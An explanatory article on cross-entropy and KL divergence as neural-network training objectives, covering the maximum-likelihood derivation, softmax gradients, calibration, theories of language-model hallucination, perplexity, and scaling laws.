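# Cross-entropy and KL divergence as training objectives of neural networks

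## What entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence are, and how maximum likelihood leads to them

Cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are closely related quantities from information theory, the mathematics of how many symbols it takes to transmit a message. Both compare two probability distributions. In machine learning, one distribution usually comes from data and the other from a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a network means changing its parameters step by step to lower a single number, the loss. For most classifiers, and for the language models behind chatbots, the loss is a cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually occurred.

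Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as the limit on how far anyone can compress messages from a given source. KL divergence is named after Kullback and Leibler, whose *On information and sufficiency* (1951) generalised Shannon's definition of information. Compression is still the easiest way to understand these quantities.

### Surprise, entropy and the wrong code

The surprise of an outcome x with probability p(x) is −log p(x). The textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) motivates the logarithm with three requirements: an event that is certain to happen should have no surprise, a less likely event should have more, and the surprises of independent events should add up. The logarithm meets the last requirement because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Base-2 logarithms measure surprise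 in bits, so heads on a fair coin has 1 bit of surprise, a four on a fair die has about 2.58, and the two together have about 3.58. Machine learning mostly uses natural logarithms, which measure surprise in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Entropy is the average surprise when outcomes come from p and p also supplies the probabilities:

H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x)

It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

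Olah (2015), in *Visual Information Theory*, connects this to message length with two imaginary characters, Bob and Alice, who use only the words dog, cat, fish and bird and want to send them in short binary messages. No codeword may be the beginning of another, or the receiver could not tell where one stops, so a codeword of length L uses up 1/2ᴸ of all the available binary strings. The average message is shortest when each word's share of the strings equals its probability. At that split, slightly increasing a word's share shortens the average message by the same amount whichever word gets the increase, so moving some of the share from one word to another gains nothing. A word x with share p(x) gets a codeword of length log₂(1/p(x)), which is the surprise of x.

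| Word | Bob's probability | Length in Bob's code | Alice's probability | Length in Alice's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| cat | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| fish | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| bird | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits |

With their own codes, Bob and Alice each need 1.75 bits per word on average, and no code does better. That is the entropy of each distribution. If Alice borrows Bob's code, her average rises to 2.25 bits. If Bob borrows Alice's, his rises to 2.375. These two figures are cross-entropies, the average surprise when outcomes come from one distribution p and another, q, supplies the probabilities:

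H(p, q) = −Σₓ p(x) log q(x)

Olah's essay reverses the order of the standard notation H(p, q), in which the speaker's distribution comes first. Olah puts the code's distribution first, as a subscript, and the speaker's second, in brackets.

KL divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that a better code would save:

KL(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence is 0.5 bits when Alice uses Bob's code and 0.625 bits when Bob uses Alice's. The two values differ because Bob's favourite word, which makes up half of what he says, has a three-bit codeword in Alice's code, while Alice's favourite has a two-bit codeword in Bob's. Because of this asymmetry, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, although people often talk about it as one.

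Like a distance, the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. It is never negative because −log is a convex function, so the average of −log(q(x)/p(x)) over outcomes from p is at least −log of the average of q(x)/p(x). That second average is the sum of q(x) over outcomes with p(x) > 0, which is at most 1, so the bound is at least zero.

### From likelihood to cross-entropy

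Suppose someone has collected n examples x₁, …, xₙ and has a network that gives every possible x a probability q(x; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters at once. Maximum likelihood is the rule of picking the θ under which the collected examples were most probable. If the examples are independent, their joint probability is a product:

L(θ) = q(x₁; θ) × q(x₂; θ) × … × q(xₙ; θ)

A product of a million numbers below one is too small for a computer to store, so practitioners take the logarithm. That turns the product into a sum and leaves the best θ where it was, because the logarithm rises whenever its argument does. Dividing by n does not move the best θ either. Flipping the sign only turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum:

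loss(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ; θ)

This is the average negative log-likelihood, also known as log loss. Now group identical examples together. Write p̂(x) for the fraction of the data equal to x (the empirical distribution), and the same number becomes

loss(θ) = −Σₓ p̂(x) log q(x; θ) = H(p̂, q) = H(p̂) + KL(p̂‖q)

H(p̂) depends only on the data, not on θ, so the θ that maximises the likelihood also minimises the cross-entropy and the KL divergence.

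In Bob's usual proportions, a sequence of eight words would contain four dogs, two cats, a fish and a bird. Bob's own distribution gives that sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁴, and Alice's gives it 2⁻¹⁹. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of each and dividing by eight gives 1.75 and 2.375 bits per word, the entropy and the cross-entropy from before. The difference of 0.625 bits per word is the KL divergence. Over eight words it adds up to 5 bits, so the sequence is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable under Bob's distribution as under Alice's. KL divergence is in this sense the rate at which evidence accumulates against the wrong distribution, which Olah offers as a point in its favour.

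The three quantities share a best θ but not a value. KL divergence has a known minimum of zero. The minimum of the cross-entropy is the entropy of the source, and for photographs or English prose nobody knows that number exactly. A loss of 2 nats per example may therefore be nearly perfect or dreadful. (For text, researchers estimate the floor by extrapolation and call it the irreducible loss.)

Most networks predict a label y from an input x, and the derivation carries over with conditional probabilities:

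loss(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

For each example, the target distribution puts all its weight on the label in the data, so the cross-entropy has only one nonzero term, the negative log of the probability the model gives that label. Olah asks how much better it would be to give a picture of a dog an 85% probability of being a dog than an 80% one. Going from 80% to 85% lowers this loss from 0.22 nats to 0.16, a difference of 0.06. Going from 1% to 6% would lower it by 1.8 nats.

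### Where the premises give way

Ten copies of one news story are not independent examples, and neither are successive frames of a video. The derivation uses independence once, to write the likelihood as a product. Without independence, the likelihood is still a product if each factor is conditional on what came before, because any joint probability splits that way: q(x₁, x₂, x₃) = q(x₁) q(x₂ | x₁) q(x₃ | x₁, x₂). Language models rely on this within a document. Independence matters again for the law of large numbers, by which the average over the sample approaches the average over the source, but versions of that law exist for dependent data too. Shalizi's *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards* reviews a monograph by the econometrician Halbert White that works out maximum likelihood for such data. Even so, ten copies of a story give it ten times the weight in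 p̂ and add hardly any information.

The gap between p̂ and p, the sample and its source, is more serious. Suppose four words from Bob are dog, dog, cat and fish. The maximum-likelihood distribution then gives dog 1/2, cat 1/4, fish 1/4 and bird 0, with a training loss of 1.5 bits. That is less than Bob's entropy of 1.75 bits, the lowest average loss that any fixed distribution can reach on fresh words from him. The training loss is a quarter of a bit lower because the distribution has memorised chance features of the sample. Worse, the first time Bob says bird, the surprise will be infinite. Four words from Bob contain no bird 59% of the time.

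The same thing can happen with whole documents or images. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the empirical distribution maximises the likelihood of the training data. A flexible enough network, trained to the minimum of the loss, would reproduce its training set and give no probability to anything else. The usual remedies are regularisation (extra terms or constraints that discourage such fits) and a check on held-out examples (ones not used in training). The held-out loss estimates H(p, q) for the real source. The fitted probabilities also don't show how large the sample was. The University of Cambridge's *Probabilistic deep learning* gives the example that three heads in four coin tosses and three million heads in four million tosses both lead to an estimate of 3/4.

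Sometimes no setting of θ matches the source. For example, if the model can only represent distributions in which cat, fish and bird are equally likely, its best fit to Bob is 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The cross-entropy is then 1.79 bits, and more words from Bob won't remove the remaining 0.04 bits of KL divergence. Stanford University's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) gives the general theorem. As the data grow, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, provided that this member is unique and some regularity conditions hold.

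Neural networks violate the uniqueness condition, since swapping two hidden units along with their weights gives a different θ but the same q. This is mostly harmless if only the predictions matter. The theorem also concerns the true maximum, whereas training a network only brings the loss down to some low value. Finally, the q nearest in KL divergence may not be the one nearest to what the user wanted. Olah writes that cross-entropy is sometimes exactly the right measure but much more often a good proxy, because the people who train a model seldom know precisely how others will use it.

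If q(x) = 0 for any x that occurs, the loss is infinite, however good the other predictions are. (p(x) = 0 is harmless, because 0 log 0 counts as 0 by convention.) Networks for discrete outcomes avoid this problem because their last step, the softmax, exponentiates scores and so never outputs exactly 0 or 1. Goodfellow and colleagues point out in the chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* that, as a result, the loss of such a model usually has no minimum. If the network can fit the data perfectly, the loss keeps approaching zero without reaching it as training pushes the scores further apart.

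### Squared error as a cross-entropy

A network that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, often trains on the squared error (y − f(x))², where f(x) is its prediction. This looks like a rival to cross-entropy and is in fact a case of it. Read the network's output as the mean of a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a fixed standard deviation σ. The negative log-likelihood of the observed y is then

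−log q(y | x) = (y − f(x))²/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

The second term is a constant, and the first is the squared error times another constant, so minimising the negative log-likelihood also minimises the squared error, whether the model is a straight line or a deep network. Many authors use "cross-entropy" only for the loss of classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues call this a misnomer in their textbook, because every negative log-likelihood is a cross-entropy between the data and a model.

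Treating squared error as a maximum likelihood objective means assuming that errors are Gaussian, with the same variance for every x. An error of 10 degrees adds a hundred times as much to the loss as an error of 1 degree, which is reasonable for Gaussian noise but gives too much weight to readings from a broken thermometer. If the noise has some other shape, the model family does not contain the true distribution, and maximum likelihood again selects the nearest member. Even then, with unlimited data and a flexible enough f, minimising the squared error gives the correct mean of y for each x, though it gives nothing else about the distribution.

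The likelihood view also suggests letting σ vary with x and training it by the same rule, which would be hard to invent by thinking about prediction errors alone. However, for continuous quantities q is a density, which can exceed 1, so the loss can be negative. With σ = 0.1, a perfect prediction has a loss of −1.38 nats. A network that controls σ can shrink it around training points that it fits exactly and drive the loss towards minus infinity, so regularisation matters here as well.

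### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so one has to choose which distribution to average over. Forward KL, KL(p‖q), averages over p, the distribution to be matched. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages over q, the model's distribution. Both reach their minimum of zero when q equals p, so the choice affects the optimum only if the model cannot match p exactly.

Suppose a target distribution has three outcomes with probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, forming two peaks with a valley between them, and the model can be either the uniform distribution or a single peak, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Forward KL is 0.32 nats for the uniform distribution and 1.58 for the single peak. The single peak's value is high almost entirely because it gives 1% probability to the third outcome, which occurs 49% of the time. Reverse KL ranks the two the other way, at 0.63 nats for the single peak and 0.68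 for the uniform distribution. The uniform distribution does worse here because it puts a third of its probability on the middle outcome, which has a probability of only 0.02 under the target. The single peak's low probability for the third outcome adds little to its reverse KL, because the model rarely produces that outcome.

Goodfellow and colleagues show the same effect with continuous curves. When they fit one Gaussian to a target with two humps, forward KL spreads it across both and reverse KL places it on one. Reverse KL picks a single mode only if the humps are far enough apart, a condition people often leave out. If the valley in the three-outcome example is raised from 0.02 to 0.10 and the peaks are lowered to 0.45, the uniform distribution is the better fit under reverse KL too, with a divergence of 0.20 nats against 0.70 for the distribution concentrated on one peak.

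Maximum likelihood leads to forward KL for a practical reason as much as a principled one. The data are samples from p, and the loss requires only the model's log-probability at each of them. Reverse KL requires samples from the model and the value of log p at each sample, which nobody can compute for human writing. It can be computed when the target is itself a network. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on a reward that reflects people's preferences, and uses reverse KL to keep the model near the target network, a frozen copy of its starting point.

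## Cross-entropy as the loss of classifiers and next-token predictors

A classifier network produces a list of raw scores called logits, one for each class. Logits can be any real numbers, but the cross-entropy loss needs probabilities, so the last step is the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. (Software subtracts the largest logit first, so that the exponentials don't overflow.)

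The loss is minus the log of the probability given to the true class, t. With the softmax written out, it becomes

loss = −log qₜ = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − zₜ

To train the network, one needs the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. The log of the sum changes with zₖ at the rate exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just qₖ. The term −zₜ contributes −1 for the true class and nothing for the others. So

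∂loss/∂zₖ = qₖ − yₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere (a "one-hot" label). The gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. Here it is for a picture of a dog that the network takes for a cat:

| Class | Logit | Probability | Label | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.665 |
| dog | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | −0.755 |
| fish | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

The loss is 1.41 nats. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit for dog and lowers the other two, mostly the one for cat. Subtracting the gradient directly from the logits would reduce the loss to 0.60 nats. In a real network, backpropagation carries the gradient's three entries back through the layers to update the weights. Once the network gives dog a probability of 0.999, no entry of the gradient exceeds 0.001 in absolute value, so the picture hardly affects training any more.

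### Why the logarithm helps

With only two classes, one logit is enough, and the softmax reduces to the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the true label is 1 and the logit is −5, so the network gives the truth a probability of 0.0067. The cross-entropy gradient is σ(z) − 1 = −0.993. Half the squared error, ½(σ(z) − 1)², has the gradient

(σ(z) − 1) × σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = −0.0066

which is 150 times smaller. The extra factor is the slope of the sigmoid, which is nearly flat at −5. At −10 the squared-error gradient is down to −0.000045, while that of the cross-entropy is almost exactly −1. With squared error, in other words, the network learns least from its worst mistakes.

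*Deep Feedforward Networks* argues that the logarithm in the loss undoes the exponential in the output, so the loss goes flat only where the answer is already right. LibreTexts' *The cross-entropy cost function* demonstrates the problem with squared error on a single neuron that has to learn to output 0. The neuron's output starts at 0.98 and barely changes for about 150 rounds of training with squared error, but falls quickly from the start with cross-entropy. The two runs use different learning rates, so their speeds are not comparable, but the long flat stretch appears only with squared error.

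The argument applies to squared error computed after a sigmoid or softmax. Squared error on the raw scores has a gradient proportional to the score minus the label, so the gradient does not vanish when the score is far from the label.

### Is cross-entropy actually better?

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, removed the softmax in this way. They compared squared error with cross-entropy on 28 tasks in language, speech recognition and vision, averaging over five random initializations for each task. They took the settings from published work that had tuned them for cross-entropy. For squared error they changed only the learning rate and, for most tasks with 42 or more classes, the scale of the targets and the weight on the true class.

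Squared error did as well as or better than cross-entropy in 22 of the 28 comparisons, including 12 of 14 in language and 7 of 8 in speech. In about half of those 22, the difference was a tenth of a percentage point or less. The largest gain for squared error was on a small dataset of sentence pairs, where it raised one older architecture's accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2%. The clearest win for cross-entropy was on the ImageNet photographs, where the image classifier EfficientNet reached 77.0% with cross-entropy and 74.6% with squared error. Since the settings favoured cross-entropy, the study is good evidence that cross-entropy has no general advantage in accuracy, but weaker evidence that squared error has one.

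Hui and Belkin also cite a 2013 comparison by Golik and colleagues, in which squared error beat cross-entropy when the network started from pretrained weights. That fits the gradient argument, since a pretrained network makes fewer of the large errors on which training with squared error stalls. In *Cut Your Losses with Squentropy*, Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023) added a squared penalty on the wrong classes to cross-entropy. They reported better accuracy than with either loss alone and better calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies more closely. Hui and Belkin's 2020 study did not cover calibration, where the theoretical case for cross-entropy is stronger.

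### Why log loss favours honest probabilities

Suppose it rains on 70% of days like today. A forecaster who states a probability q of rain has an expected log loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Log loss is strictly proper because KL divergence is zero only when the stated and true distributions match. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is also strictly proper, but accuracy is not.

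| Stated chance of rain | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.69 nats | 0.246 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.61 nats | 0.210 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.76 nats | 0.250 | 70% |
| 99% | 1.39 nats | 0.294 | 70% |
| 100% | infinite | 0.300 | 70% |

Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% the forecast lies, so these forecasters all get the same score. Average absolute error is worse, because a forecast of 100% gets the best score.

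Log loss and the Brier score differ mainly in how they treat confident errors. A network that gives the correct class a probability of one in a million has a log loss of 13.8 nats, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The Brier score for the same error is just under 1, about what it would be at one in a thousand. If a network has a log loss of 0.01 nats on each of 999 examples and 13.8 on one more, that one example more than doubles its average loss, to 0.024. Whether this is desirable depends on the use. An insurer may well care about the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, but someone sorting holiday photographs does not.

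Sometimes a network's confident prediction is right and the label is wrong. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.999999 to dog for a picture of a dog that was labelled cat. The gradient on the cat logit is then almost −1, while a correctly labelled dog produces almost no gradient, so the wrong label affects the update more than thousands of correct ones. With squared error after a softmax, the wrong label would also produce almost no gradient, because the softmax is saturated. This protects the network from gross mislabelling, but it also prevents the network from correcting its own gross errors. Log loss also trains the network to predict the labels rather than the true classes. If annotators randomly label 5% of dogs as cats, the best prediction for a dog is 95% dog.

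Strict properness also concerns averages over the true distribution, but a network trains on a finite sample. Once it classifies every training example correctly, further training still pushes its logits apart, which makes it more confident even on new examples it gets wrong. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident, unlike a small network from the 1990s. Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen to minimise log loss on held-out data. Dividing the logits in the dog example by 2 lowers the probability of cat from 0.665 to 0.506 and the loss from 1.41 nats to 1.18. Accuracy doesn't change, because the classes keep the same ranking.

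*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that some of the most accurate newer image models were also among the best calibrated, so large networks are not always overconfident.

Label smoothing instead changes the targets, taking a small share ε of the probability from the true label and spreading it evenly over all classes. With ε = 0.1 and three classes, the target for dog becomes 0.933 and the other two become 0.033. The gradient is still prediction minus target, but it now reaches zero at finite logits, when the logit for dog exceeds the others by 3.33, so the network has no incentive to scale logits up forever. The minimum loss is the entropy of the smoothed target, 0.29 nats here, rather than zero. The drawback is that the loss now rewards matching the smoothed distribution rather than the true one, so a network that could justifiably assign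 99.9% to a class learns to assign about 93%. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that smoothing improved calibration but made a network a worse teacher for a smaller one trained on its outputs.

### Next-token prediction

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, units of text that are often words or parts of words. The vocabulary typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The negative log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, by the chain rule for conditional probabilities.

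Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22 nats, which add up to 3.22, or 1.07 per token. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the total loss as much as raising the 0.5 to 1.

Each position uses the same softmax and gradient formula as the picture of the dog. During training, the model predicts from the real preceding text, even where it would have written something else, so a passage of a thousand tokens gives about a thousand classification problems at once. When the model generates text, it predicts from its own earlier output, and the training loss does not measure how well it recovers from a bad token.

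Cross-entropy is also strictly proper for next-token prediction. If an opening continues one way in 60% of cases and another way in 40%, a model minimizes the loss by predicting those probabilities. This holds whether the two continuations phrase the same fact differently or contradict each other. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the best available prediction spreads probability over all the dates, and sampling from it produces one particular date, stated without hedging.

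### Does low cross-entropy lead to false statements?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) formalizes that observation as a theorem about base models, which are models that have been pretrained on text but not trained further. In this field, a "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood. The theorem extends an earlier result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) to questions with prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know".

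The theorem assumes that plausible strings divide into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and that the training text contains only valid ones. Real text also contains mistakes, which should only increase the model's error rate. A string is likely if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The model is calibrated, in the weak sense the theorem requires, if likely strings make up the same share of its output as of real text. The difference between the two shares is δ.

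Now use the model as a judge of validity. Show it a mixture of half real text and half randomly chosen errors, and count every likely string as valid. Suppose it wrongly accepts 10% of all errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model generates. Suppose it also wrongly rejects 30% of real text. If the model is calibrated, then 30% of its own output consists of unlikely strings as well. Valid strings are too few to account for much of that, so nearly all of it must be errors. The model therefore generates errors about 40% of the time, twice its 20% misclassification rate on the mixture. In general,

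error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Cross-entropy training affects δ. If the probabilities of all likely strings are multiplied by a factor s and the distribution is renormalised, the derivative of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is the total probability the model gives those strings minus their true total probability. This difference is another form of the softmax gradient. Unless δ is zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to approximate that rescaling should end training with a small δ.

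The bound matters where no classifier could do well, as with facts that follow no pattern. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, and nothing else in the text helps to choose between them. The share of facts seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next fact will be new, so the data can be used to estimate how often such cases occur. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The full theorem subtracts terms for sample size and the number of wrong answers. For a perfectly calibrated model, these terms lower the 20% bound by about 2 percentage points with a hundred million training examples and by about 12 with one million.

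Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination relates to calibration and to the share of facts seen once, using simple word-pair models trained on facts about films. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucinations by up to 40% without loss of accuracy. The reduction was significant in 6 of 8 configurations. This supports the claim that better calibration comes with more hallucination, at least in small models and in larger ones fine-tuned on short biographies.

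Not every language model has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program makes no errors if it looks up answers to a fixed set of questions and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a program has a very high cross-entropy on ordinary text, however. Turning a base model into a chatbot can also change its calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning.

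Several replies question whether calibration is the real cause. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's original framework to show that a simpler property is enough, namely that the model assigns some probability to statements outside its training data. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't solve the problem for a model that still generates new statements. But the framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can compute a sum it has never seen.

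Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, attribute hallucination to limited memory. In their setting, the model only has to distinguish a finite list of known facts from everything else, and may treat anything unseen as false. They prove that the number of bits needed to store each fact equals the KL divergence between the model's confidence scores on facts and on non-facts. If the model accepts every fact and a fraction ε of non-facts, it needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, which is 6.6 bits for a 1% false-acceptance rate and 20 bits for one in a million. With too few bits, the model minimizes log loss by accepting all the facts and giving some non-facts the same high confidence. It would therefore make confident errors even with perfect data and permission to reject anything unseen, although access to an external database would help.

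These explanations are compatible and apply to different errors. A model may get a birthday wrong because the date never appeared in the training text, or because it appeared once and the model did not retain it. Neither explanation covers a model that has learned something false or represents a problem badly, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that better calibration does not correct such a model. More data can help with missing facts. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) describes a proof that enough good data and suitable training can make hallucinations arbitrarily rare, but argues that no model that generalises can guarantee correctness in a world that keeps producing new cases.

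Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations in finished chatbots largely on grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer would lose 3 points and a right one would earn 1, so guessing would improve the expected score only above 75% confidence. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the mathematics but argues that users would dislike the result.

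Calibration alone does not determine how often a model would have to abstain. A model that is right 75% of the time and assigns 75% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a less extreme case, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

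## Cross-entropy as a measure of language-model progress

Researchers train language models with cross-entropy loss and also compare them by their loss on held-out text, because it takes little compute to measure and falls smoothly as a model improves. They often report it as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token in nats, which is also called log-perplexity. The three tokens from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, had an average loss of 1.07 nats, so their perplexity is 2.92. A uniform choice among 2.92 options at every step would give the same loss.

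Both figures depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second model gives the same passage the same total probability, 0.04, but its tokenizer cuts the passage into four tokens instead of three. The total loss is still 3.22 nats, but the average falls to 0.80 nats per token and the perplexity to 2.24. The second model looks much better, although it predicts the passage equally well.

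The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it (an ordinary English letter takes one):

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (number of bytes × ln 2)

If the passage is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.39 bits per byte. Scoring only the standard tokenization still slightly overstates the loss, because a tokenizer could usually split the same string in several ways. The choice of text affects the loss far more. Program code is more repetitive than prose, so a loss of 0.9 nats on code and a loss of 1.9 on web pages may come from equally good models.

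### Scaling laws and the irreducible loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power used for training. With enough data, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Their formulas imply that loss would approach zero as models grow, but Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve would have to level off above zero because text has entropy.

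Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, their model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

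L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats per token

An earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using roughly the same amount of computation. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99. Chinchilla's loss is only 0.06 nats lower, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

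Because the exponents are small, halving the second term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much data. If a lab's resources grow by the same factor every year and nothing else changes, its loss should therefore fall by less each year.

E is the irreducible loss. If it equals the entropy of text, the other two terms are the KL divergence between the text and the model. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) proposed this interpretation in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They concluded that billion-parameter models of photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels had almost no KL divergence left to remove.

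For text, the identification is much shakier, because nobody has measured E. It is the value that a fitted curve approaches as N and D go to infinity, far beyond any model in the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a published plot, fitted the same formula again and got E = 1.82. They also pointed out that the original error bars were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. With the new constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, close to the old figure, but the part above E, which a better model could remove, shrinks by more than a third, from 0.25 nats to 0.16.

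Even if E is estimated perfectly, it may be higher than the entropy of text, because it is the limit of the loss for one kind of network trained with one method. If that kind of network cannot represent the true distribution, E includes some KL divergence that a different design could remove. No experiment could show that E equals the entropy, though a loss well below E on the same text with the same tokenizer would show that E is too high.

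The power law may also hold for only part of the loss. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) splits cross-entropy into three terms. The first, error-entropy, describes how widely the correct token's rank varies in the model's ordering of possible next tokens. The other two concern how well the model's scores match those ranks and how confident the scores are. Across 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size, only error-entropy followed a robust power law, while the others hardly changed. Error-entropy makes up most of a small model's loss but a smaller share of a large one's, which could explain why large models improve more slowly than the original laws predict. However, the original laws include no constant for a minimum loss, and adding one, such as E, would also produce a slowdown. The finding is therefore partly a proposal about what that constant contains.

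### From loss to abilities

There is good evidence that a language model's loss is related to what it can do. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks and found that average scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

Scores on individual tasks follow less regular trends. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published attempts to predict task scores from the losses of smaller models. A linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using a different validation set, could change the trend completely.

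Arithmetic accounts for some of this. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%, so a modest improvement in prediction can look like a new ability. The average loss also gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. If a skill affects one token in a thousand, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.004 nats.

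### OpenAI's loss curve

Frontier AI laboratories long kept their losses secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. (Prediction and compression are equivalent because, as in Bob's code, the length of a word's optimal codeword matches how surprising the word is.) On this view, developers should track progress in compression, and Pachocki wants them to adopt perplexity as a common metric that can inform shared safety standards.

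*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports base-model log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. As Raschka points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), these figures measure next-token prediction rather than success at tasks.

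The exponential of minus the loss is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigns to the correct next tokens. It is 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for a model with a loss of 0.76. Over a thousand-token file, the total loss of the 0.76 model is 150 nats, or about 216 bits, lower than GPT-4's.

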